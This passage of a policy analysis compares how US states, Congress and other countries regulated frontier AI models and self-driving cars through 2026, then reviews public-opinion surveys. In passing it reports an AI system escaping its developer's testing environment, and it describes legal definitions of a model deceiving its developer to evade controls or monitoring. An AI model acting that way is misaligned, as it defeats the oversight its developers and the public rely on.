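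The bill passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated models according to their cost and size, when a smaller model in a sensitive setting could be just as dangerous, and he feared it would give the public a false sense of security. France and Germany had made a similar argument ten months earlier. Newsom did not dispute that the risks were real, and he asked a group of academics for advice on a better law.

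Their report, published in June 2025, recommended making companies disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that advice. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not ban risky releases or require audits. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, saying that the state could protect the public while its AI industry kept growing. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

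New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way after the legislature passed it. The June 2025 version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December 2025, the newsletter Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was trying to turn the bill into a copy of SB 53. She signed it later that month, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

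The legislatures of two large states had voted for rules that could keep a model off the market, but neither governor let the rule become law. Both wanted to keep AI companies in their states, and both could cite the risk of acting alone.

Illinois then restored some of the strictness that had been lost. Its bill, SB 315, passed in the spring of 2026 and has since become law. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it is the only one of the three state laws to require third-party audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days.

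In September 2026, Newsom signed two more California laws on AI, SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a system for certifying independent evaluators of AI and a register of AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The laws give the state a supply of approved inspectors, which it would need if it ever made inspections compulsory.

### The attempt to stop state laws

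While states were writing AI laws, opponents in Washington tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. States could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to use. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China.

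In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican who worried about losing state protections for children and musicians. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day. On July 1, the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

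The vote overstates the opposition to the moratorium, because its supporters, including Cruz, also voted to remove it once the deal had failed. The moratorium did face opposition across party lines. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the opponents.

Supporters of a moratorium tried again within months. S&P Global (2025) reported that business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce, wanted one in the annual defense bill or an executive order. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. Much of that sum was extra tax revenue from a productivity boom the group expected from AI, so the estimate depends heavily on that forecast.

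Congress did not act, and on December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. According to ML Strategies (2026), a Washington consulting firm, the order called for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework" and described excessive state regulation as an obstacle. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. It also called for a legislative proposal to override state laws, with exceptions such as child safety and states' own purchases of AI, according to DC Journal.

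An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. It can only start lawsuits, attach conditions to funding and ask Congress to act. The lawsuits had an early success in Colorado, which had passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on April 9, 2026. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and that the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Within three days a court blocked enforcement, and Colorado's legislators moved to replace the law with a narrower one. The Colorado law covered uses of AI, however, and the case did not affect state laws on frontier models.

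The White House sent Congress its proposal on March 20, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) notes that it imposed no immediate duties. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) called the plan unlikely to succeed, partly because Congress was busy with the war in Iran and the federal budget. In late May, K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) still described federal preemption as incomplete. The White House then tried pairing preemption with new federal rules to protect children, according to Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the Washington office of a privacy professionals' association. He blames quarrels among Republicans for the earlier failures.

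### The Great American AI Act

Trump also took a small step toward oversight. In June 2026, after alarm over the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, he signed the order on voluntary national security and cybersecurity reviews of new frontier models by the government.

Two days after Roll Call reported that order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had pressed for more robotaxi data, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It offered Democrats binding federal duties for frontier developers and Republicans preemption of state laws. The sponsors reasoned that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines," so a person's protection should not depend on where they live.

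The draft took most of its duties from the state laws. Large developers would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, and all frontier developers would have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone might die or be badly hurt. The draft's main addition was a system of independent verification organizations, private auditors with a federal license. They would have to inspect each large developer every six months and refer the case to the authorities if they found an imminent catastrophic risk.

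In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. They could still regulate how companies offer and use models. A document from Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," but the bill did not distinguish this from preemption.

The line between developing a model and offering it to the public would be hard to draw in practice. In an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a chatbot law's rule about how a company presents its chatbot to users would probably survive, but the same law might also require changes to how the company trains the model. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 has a similar problem separating the sale of a self-driving car from its use.

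Opponents focused on preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the bill would turn the existing minimum of state protection into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the attention to catastrophic risk but thought the bill gave too little protection in exchange for the powers it took from the states. The House Democratic Commission on AI announced its opposition to the draft within hours. The federal audits would also expire after three years, so the states were being asked to exchange permanent laws for temporary ones, although they would regain their powers at about the same time.

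### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan turned the part about frontier models into a bill, the FRONTIER Act. They kept the proposal for one national standard in place of a patchwork of state laws. According to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the four cosponsors, supported the bill because an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week and she wanted such incidents made public. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill only a first step.

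The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would set duties by the size of the developer. A "large" developer is one that, over three years, has had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an independent audit each year. A "very large" developer, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also face assessments by licensed auditors. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, supported the bill because it would leave startups alone.

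Those auditors would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. An auditor would have to compare, say, faster medical research with a small chance of a cyberattack that causes a billion dollars in damage, and there is no accepted way to do that. Federal car standards have to be objective, but the bill would have each auditor propose its own methods for the Commerce Department to approve.

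The bill also moved closer to the state laws in one respect. Its July version added deception, which the June draft had left out, to the list of serious safety incidents. It covers cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the catastrophic risk has grown.

None of this became law before the elections. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. That month, Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

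### The accord of September 2026

By then, many in Washington were alarmed. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, found that members of both parties were putting forward proposals because they feared that developers were losing control of their models. The leaders of the major AI companies were also asking for a slower pace and a federal law. In *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) quote Trump's response that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and that only China was happy about it. He also called the safety warnings a hoax.

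Two weeks later he signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also reported plans for a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

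Biden and Trump disagreed about almost all AI policy, but both asked companies for promises. Trump asked for more than Biden had, because his accord included outside auditors. In December the White House's new Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire the auditors. A company that has signed an accord at the White House may find the deadline hard to ignore, but no act of Congress backs it.

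### After the midterms

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Many Democrats had already rejected the FRONTIER Act because it would preempt state laws. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*) described the party's leaders as annoyed with Trahan for going over their heads. On November 19, she outlined a new version in which federal law would be a minimum that states could exceed. Obernolte had not signed on by early December.

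Two competing proposals appeared within weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the earlier one. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status on December 4, 2026 | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Bill, Democratic sponsor | Independent auditors | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
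| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Bill, Democratic sponsor | Independent auditors | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft, sponsors from both parties | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

MONITOR would introduce prior approval for language models in the United States, which NHTSA has never had for cars. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, companies are already waiting for government approval that no statute requires. SAFE would go further by letting officials restrict the use of AI to build better AI, but most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it passed.

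The president can still veto any of these bills. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a law stronger than the original FRONTIER Act in early 2027, because Democrats need only four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster and Trump may want to be on the winning side. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the threat of a veto to keep any law light. To override a veto, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. Londono's argument looks stronger because that is so many, unless Trump changes his mind.

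The Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that very different kinds of Democrats won in November. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had left open the possibility of a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it because it would take work from their own committees.

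California may move first again. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the states the best hope for quick action. On November 18, California published a report, commissioned by Newsom, that recommends powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to improve itself. These recommendations go well beyond SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed two years earlier. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work on them with the legislature starting in January.

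## Were language models really regulated more strictly?

California has detailed laws on both technologies, so it is a good place to check whether the rules matched the rhetoric. Suppose one company launches a driverless taxi fleet there in 2026 and another releases a frontier model.

*Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, requires the taxi company to have a permit. To charge fares, the company also needs approval from the state's utilities commission. A federal order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires it to report crashes. The model developer's main duties come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer in the table has annual revenue above $500 million, because the law imposes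 more duties on developers of that size.

| Question | Driverless taxi fleet | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Is permission needed first? | Yes, from the DMV and the utilities commission | No |
| Who must show safety? | The company, to the DMV's satisfaction | The developer publishes its own safety framework and risk assessments, which no agency has to accept |
| What must the company report, and how fast? | Serious crashes within 5 days and lesser ones monthly; mileage and immobilized cars quarterly; police notices within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or be badly hurt; risks from internal use, normally every 3 months |
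| Who can stop the product? | The DMV and the utilities commission, by suspending permits; NHTSA can order a recall | Nobody, under SB 53 |
| What is the largest penalty? | Loss of the permit; for failing to report crashes, up to $27,874 per violation per day and about $139 million for a related series | $1 million per violation |
| Who pays for harm? | The company must prove in advance that it can pay damages | SB 53 requires no insurance, so injured people rely on ordinary liability law |

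### Permission and proof of safety

Before the taxi company can get its DMV permit, it must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must then submit a safety case covering the hardware, the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations, which the DMV can ask outside experts to review. The DMV grants the permit only if it is satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk.

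The test miles prove little by themselves. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, the transportation engineer Steven Shladover calculates that American traffic produces one injury crash for every 61,000 hours of driving and one fatal crash for every 3.6 million hours. Driving the 50,000 test miles at 25 miles an hour takes only 2,000 hours. A car that injured people ten times as often as human drivers would probably still complete them without hurting anyone. The DMV therefore has to rely heavily on the safety case, which is a matter of judgment.

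The utilities commission reviews passenger safety and accessibility. A company has to explain, for example, how it would respond to a hostile person outside the car and how a blind passenger would find the right vehicle. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows how long the two approvals can take. The DMV approved a larger service area and a new vehicle for Waymo on November 21, 2025. Waymo applied to the commission about two months later and got its approval on August 14, 2026. The commission had approved each of two earlier expansions in less than two months, but this time its staff wanted to know more about how Waymo kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and looked after riders during major disruptions.

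San Diego's transit agency had protested because it feared that stranded cars would block its trolley tracks, and it wanted local governments to have a say in whether the service came to their area. San Diego's taxi committee had protested because it was worried about taxi drivers' jobs. The commission's staff rejected both protests because the commission had already settled the policy questions and the DMV was responsible for road safety. The company must satisfy both the commission and the DMV, but it does not have to reargue the case for driverless taxis in every city.

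SB 53 has no comparable step. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and how it reduces that risk. It must also publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments for each new model, but it can do so on the day of release. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the frameworks include independent assessments, but the statute only requires a developer to explain its approach to using outside assessors.

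The developer must follow its own framework, so a cautious developer that promises a lot has more ways to break the law than one that promises little. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### What the companies must report

Under the federal order, the taxi company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to the hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It must report most other crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

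These rules used to be stricter. Before June 2025, companies had to report some crashes within one day, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) adds that companies no longer have to file monthly reports or repeat another company's report of the same crash. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the government's decision to keep the order but objected that the new version exempted some crashes and did little about underreporting.

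California has protected itself against further loosening of the federal crash reporting rules. Companies must send the DMV a copy of their federal reports on crashes in the state, and if NHTSA rescinds its order, the June 2025 requirements will still apply there. The DMV also collects quarterly figures on miles driven and on cars that become immobilized. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains. The rules set no fine for the notice, but the DMV can then demand video and sensor data.

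SB 53's 24-hour deadline for emergencies is shorter than the federal deadline for a fatal crash, but SB 53 requires reports of far fewer events. A developer must report an incident if someone is hurt because the developer lost control of a model or an outsider gained access to its weights. It must also report a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, if it happens in specified circumstances such as an autonomous cyberattack. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer, which SB 53 defines much as the FRONTIER Act does.

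A taxi company therefore has to report a dented bumper, while a developer whose model stole $100 million might have nothing to report under SB 53. The bill was broader at first, but late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

The public also learns less about models. NHTSA publishes most of what companies report about crashes, although they can ask it to withhold a few items, including their account of what happened. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state will instead publish anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027.

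### Stopping the product and paying for harm

The DMV can reduce a taxi company's fleet, area or hours, require a human on board, or suspend the permit immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard. In 2023 it withdrew Cruise's permission to run driverless taxis. Shladover attributes this to the company's failure to report fully and promptly on a crash in which one of its cars dragged an injured person. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

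If a developer breaks SB 53, only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum penalty at $10 million. The final penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has to report critical incidents, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

The federal fine for an unreported crash grows daily, and for a single report it could pass $1 million only after about 36 days. Neither penalty would matter much to a company with billions in revenue. Losing a permit is far more serious for a taxi company, which cannot operate without one.

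The taxi company must also show that it can pay for injuries and damage, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. California's first testing rules set the amount at $5 million, as Autoblog (2014) reported. SB 53 has no such requirement. It leaves existing legal remedies in place, but someone harmed by a model would have to find a legal basis for suing the developer, who might blame the user.

A company can avoid many of the car rules if its product falls into a different category. Tesla's "Robotaxi" service in the Bay Area has a human in the driver's seat. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla operates it under the same kind of permit as a limousine company and does not have to file the safety reports required of Waymo. Model developers can similarly avoid SB 53 if they use less computation than its threshold.

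The difference in how the two technologies are regulated is also smaller in most other states. Arizona's 2018 order let taxi companies certify their own cars, and most states have no law on frontier models. Federal law does not require prior approval for either product.

### Britain, Germany, Japan and China

Britain has regulated self-driving cars more strictly than language models. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to have government authorization and sets the goal that they be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorized vehicle drives, and withholding safety information from the government can be a crime. The government planned to have the full system in place in late 2027, with some pilot services earlier.

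Britain also hosted the Bletchley Park meeting six months before the act became law, but it seems to have no statute on frontier models. The Labour government promised one in July 2024 but had not published a bill by the end of 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release with the companies' cooperation, but it has no legal power to block a release.

Germany has allowed level 4 vehicles in approved areas since 2021. The vehicle needs a permit from the federal motor transport authority, a state authority must approve the area, and a human supervisor must be able to deactivate the vehicle remotely. A model developer needs no such permit in Germany, but it must follow the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission can restrict a model and impose fines far larger than California's. Germany's requirements for permission before launch are therefore stricter for cars than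 for models, but the penalties for models are heavy enough that the overall difference in strictness is smaller than in Britain.

Since April 2023, Japan has required level 4 self-driving services to get a permit from the local public safety commission. Its 2025 AI law mainly promotes research and use. The law lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but it has no fines. Japan's leaders have also said they want the country to be the most AI-friendly in the world, so even their rhetoric doesn't fit the claim that language models were regulated more strictly.

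China requires approval for both technologies. Chinese cities issue permits for robotaxis, and national authorities approved the first two level 3 car models for use on public roads in December 2025. Officials check cars mainly for safe driving and chatbots largely for political content, so it is hard to call either process stricter. China still comes closest of the four jurisdictions to regulating language models more strictly, but none clearly holds a frontier model to a higher legal standard than a driverless car.

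### Two readings of the car record

People who agree that cars faced real restrictions can disagree about whether those restrictions were a mistake. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier argue in the institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* that fear delayed a life-saving technology. They count more than 278,000 traffic deaths from 2018 to 2024, after Congress failed to pass its first bills on self-driving cars. They accept that the bills would not have prevented all of these deaths, but describe an "invisible graveyard" of people who die because governments are too cautious.

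They think states are repeating the mistake with AI. More than 1,500 proposals were pending when they wrote, and they object that many are based on the assumption that the present is safe enough to be worth preserving. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and release leading models.

The figure of 278,000 traffic deaths is a poor guide to the harm done by delay. Many states already allowed the cars, and the 2017 bills could not have made the software ready sooner, except perhaps by attracting investment. Even in 2026, Waymo had only about 3,000 vehicles, according to Electrek, in a country with more than 280 million. A fleet several times larger could have prevented only a tiny share of those deaths. The argument against delay gets stronger as the fleets grow, because each month's delay then affects many more trips. Waymo's own published comparisons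 also support it, showing far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have in the same cities.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who advised NHTSA on safety, thinks there was too little oversight. In 2016 she asked a Senate committee to regulate AI in vehicles, without success. In her 2023 *IEEE Spectrum* article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she linked automotive AI to at least 25 deaths in the United States and argued that language models share its weaknesses. Both make statistical guesses based on their training data, and both can fail unpredictably when something changes. Small differences can alter the result, such as the angle of the sun when a car drives down a street or the order of the words given to a chatbot.

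One of Cummings's examples is a Cruise car that hit the back of an articulated bus. Its software used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where the bus ended, and rejected data from sensors that had detected it correctly. Cummings concludes that companies must keep updating their models and that regulators should set operating limits and issue permits. She opposes a ban or even a pause. She also wants governments to hire more people who understand the technology, since otherwise they depend on the industry's advice.

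Some of her evidence, including the 2016 death of a Tesla driver using Autopilot, involves driver assistance that a human was supposed to supervise, so it is less relevant to cars that do all the driving. California already had the kind of permits she wanted, so her criticism applies better to the federal government. Her contrast between a language model that may produce nonsense and a car that can kill has also become less convincing, because by 2026 legislators were worried about models that could carry out cyberattacks on their own.

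Thierer and Cummings disagree partly because he is most concerned about people killed by human drivers while better cars are unavailable, and she is most concerned about people killed by software that a company released too early. Both blame Congress for failing to act, though he wanted it to override state rules and she wanted it to impose limits. Better crash data could settle some of their disagreement about cars, but not the one about language models, because there is no equivalent of deaths per mile for a model that people use for thousands of different tasks.

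Shladover doubts that the two technologies should face the same standard. He argues that driving software needs to be much more dependable than a language model because driving mistakes endanger everyone on the road. He was writing when chatbots mostly produced text, and his argument is weaker for models that can act. But it is still a reasonable defense of California's heavier rules for cars, which do not have to reflect hostility to the technology.

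### Burden, tone and direction of change

Self-driving cars faced a heavier legal burden than language models in California, and also needed more permission in Britain, Germany and Japan. Even so, American and British officials often presented cars as an opportunity and frontier models as a danger. This was much less true in Japan, and Germany had argued for lighter rules on models.

The direction of change also helps explain why language models seemed to be regulated more strictly. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the law the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Developers went from almost no duties of this kind to some, and by late 2026 Congress had a bill that would require approval before release. California had required permits for self-driving cars for over a decade, so each new rule was a smaller change.

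Rules for self-driving cars moved in different directions. The federal government reduced crash reporting and proposed dropping equipment requirements, while Texas introduced a state authorization. California's 2026 rules increased oversight but also allowed driverless heavy trucks. The state's utilities commission was considering a further simplification, proposed by Baker (2026) in *Track 1A Decision*, under which a robotaxi built without windshield wipers or a speedometer would no longer need an exemption from inspection rules that mention them. Baker still insisted that the commission must deal with passenger safety "before companies offer this service."

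In most of these places, models didn't face stricter law than cars, so public opinion, lobbying and the other proposed causes instead have to explain why officials sounded more worried about models, and why rules for models were growing while Washington was loosening its rules for cars.

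## Did the public see the two technologies differently?

Surveys show that Americans had been wary of self-driving cars for years before they became more worried about AI in 2023. Governments welcomed the cars anyway, so politicians do not seem to have been following public opinion when they treated the two technologies differently.

### Fear of self-driving cars

In May 2017, four months before the House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 4,135 American adults for *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017). According to the chapter *Americans’ attitudes toward driverless vehicles*, 54% were worried about the development of driverless vehicles, 40% were enthusiastic, and 56% would not want to ride in one.

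People agreed much more about rules. Requiring a human in the driver's seat who could take control in an emergency was favored by 87%, including 53% who favored it strongly. Ten months later, Arizona allowed cars with nobody inside. Many people also doubted the main argument for the cars, which was safety. Only 39% expected widespread use to reduce traffic deaths and injuries, and 30% expected it to increase them.

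Other polls from around the time of the House vote had similar results. Fortune (2017) reported that 51% of people in a September survey were unlikely to ride in a self-driving car and 38% were likely to. Lucia (2018) reported that most of the 3,297 adults Gallup surveyed by mail that fall were uncomfortable with self-driving cars.

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' club, has regularly surveyed people since 2016 on whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In 2016, 75% of U.S. drivers said they would be (Automotive Fleet, *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). The figure was 78% in early 2017 (Gajanan, *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*, 2017). It fell to 63% later that year but had risen to 73% by April 2018, after several crashes (Hawkins, *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll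 says*). It was 55% in 2022 and 68% in 2023 (Automotive Fleet, *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*).

In the latest survey, from 2025, 61% of respondents were afraid, 26% were unsure and 13% would trust a self-driving car, according to KQAK's *AAA*. Kelley Blue Book reports a sample of 888 adults and a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points.

The share of Americans who said they were afraid fell from 78% to 61%, but this may not mean growing acceptance, because trust fell too. In early 2017, 19% would have trusted the car and only 4% were unsure, according to Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017). AAA may have changed how it offered the "unsure" answer, in which case some people who would once have said they were afraid now say they don't know.

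Two other long-running surveys found that confidence had declined. The share of Gallup respondents who thought all or mostly human-driven cars would make the roads safest rose from 47% in 2018 to 58% in October 2025, as James reported in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers had become less comfortable with robotaxis and more likely to prefer level 2 driver assistance.

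Safety groups have also paid for polls. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for federal standards, found in January 2018 that 64% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, according to TechYes. The figure was 83% in the group's 2023 poll, according to ITS Digest's *Americans Concerned About Sharing Roadways with Driverless Cars*, and 81% in its newest one, according to AI Online. The 2,000 respondents to the 2023 poll had volunteered for online surveys, according to WardsAuto.

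A sponsor that wants stricter rules has a reason to ask people about their concerns rather than their hopes, and about half of the 64% in 2018 were only "somewhat concerned." Still, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) found nearly as much unease. Of the 1,112 citizens surveyed in May, 69% were very or somewhat worried about the use of driverless cars, and 71% wanted more regulation of them.

### Concern about AI

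Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38% in 2022. That share rose to 52% in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In the latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, only 9% were more excited than concerned.

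Some of the worry is older than chatbots. In Pew's May 2017 survey, 72% of respondents were worried about a future in which robots and computers do many human jobs, according to The Day's *Opinions toward driverless vehicles split in Pew survey*. Fewer, 54%, were worried about driverless vehicles.

Between 2022 and 2023, AAA's measure of fear of self-driving cars rose 13 points and Pew's measure of concern about AI rose 14. The similarity may be a coincidence, since AAA's figures had fluctuated before. It could also be because people had become warier of new technology in general, or because news about chatbots had changed how they thought about any machine that makes decisions.

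*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults, in which 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. A 2026 poll by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities in both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*.

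### The closest thing to a shared question

None of these figures shows which technology worried people more, because the questions differ. Pew came closest to asking the same question about both. In 2021 it asked people which would be their "greater concern" if driverless passenger vehicles became widespread: that the government would go too far in regulating them, or not far enough. In 2023 it offered the same choice about regulating chatbots as "chatbots like ChatGPT become more widespread." The figures come from Pew Research Center (2022) and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 131 Internet Topline* (2023).

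| | Driverless passenger vehicles | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November 1-7, 2021 | July 17-23, 2023 |
| Who answered | 5,153 adults | 3,813 adults who had heard of ChatGPT |
| Government will not go far enough | 55% | 67% |
| Government will go too far | 43% | 31% |

The share of people who feared weak regulation was 12 points higher for chatbots than for self-driving cars. Part of this gap could come from leaving out the quarter of the 2023 sample who had heard nothing about ChatGPT. But the gap would disappear only if roughly four in five of those people feared too much regulation, which seems unlikely. The surveys were also 20 months apart, and concern about AI as a whole rose during that time, so Pew might have found a smaller gap if it had asked about cars again in 2023.

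For both technologies, more people feared too little regulation than too much. That wasn't unusual for a new technology. When Pew asked the same question in 2021 about police use of facial recognition and about brain implants, about half feared too little regulation of each.

Pew's 2021 survey also shows how much results depend on how a question is worded. Pew Research Center's *Americans cautious about the deployment of driverless cars* reports that 44% thought widespread use of the cars was a bad idea for society, 63% did not want to ride in one, and 87% wanted testing standards higher than those for ordinary cars. The same people gave all these answers in the same week, so a writer could use the survey to describe the public as divided or as nearly unanimous.

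AAA asks about a person's own fear, while Pew asks about AI in daily life and offers a middle answer, which 37% chose in 2026. Someone afraid to ride in a robotaxi can take the bus and may see no need for a law, but keeping AI out of daily life is harder. Pew's question also covers AI of every kind, and *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) lists driverless cars among the uses of AI. Some people who told Pew they were concerned about AI may have had cars in mind.

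Many respondents also hardly knew the products they were asked about. Kacholia's *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI* found that 55% of voters had heard "nothing at all" about ChatGPT in March 2023. Self-driving cars were better known, but some people confused them with driver assistance. In AAA's 2023 survey, 22% expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision. Estimates of how many Americans have ridden in a driverless car also vary. Gallup found 10% in October 2025, Pew 5% four months later, and YouGov 4% in May 2026. Gallup's figure may include people who rode in cars that needed a human driver.

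### Robotaxi riders and chatbot users

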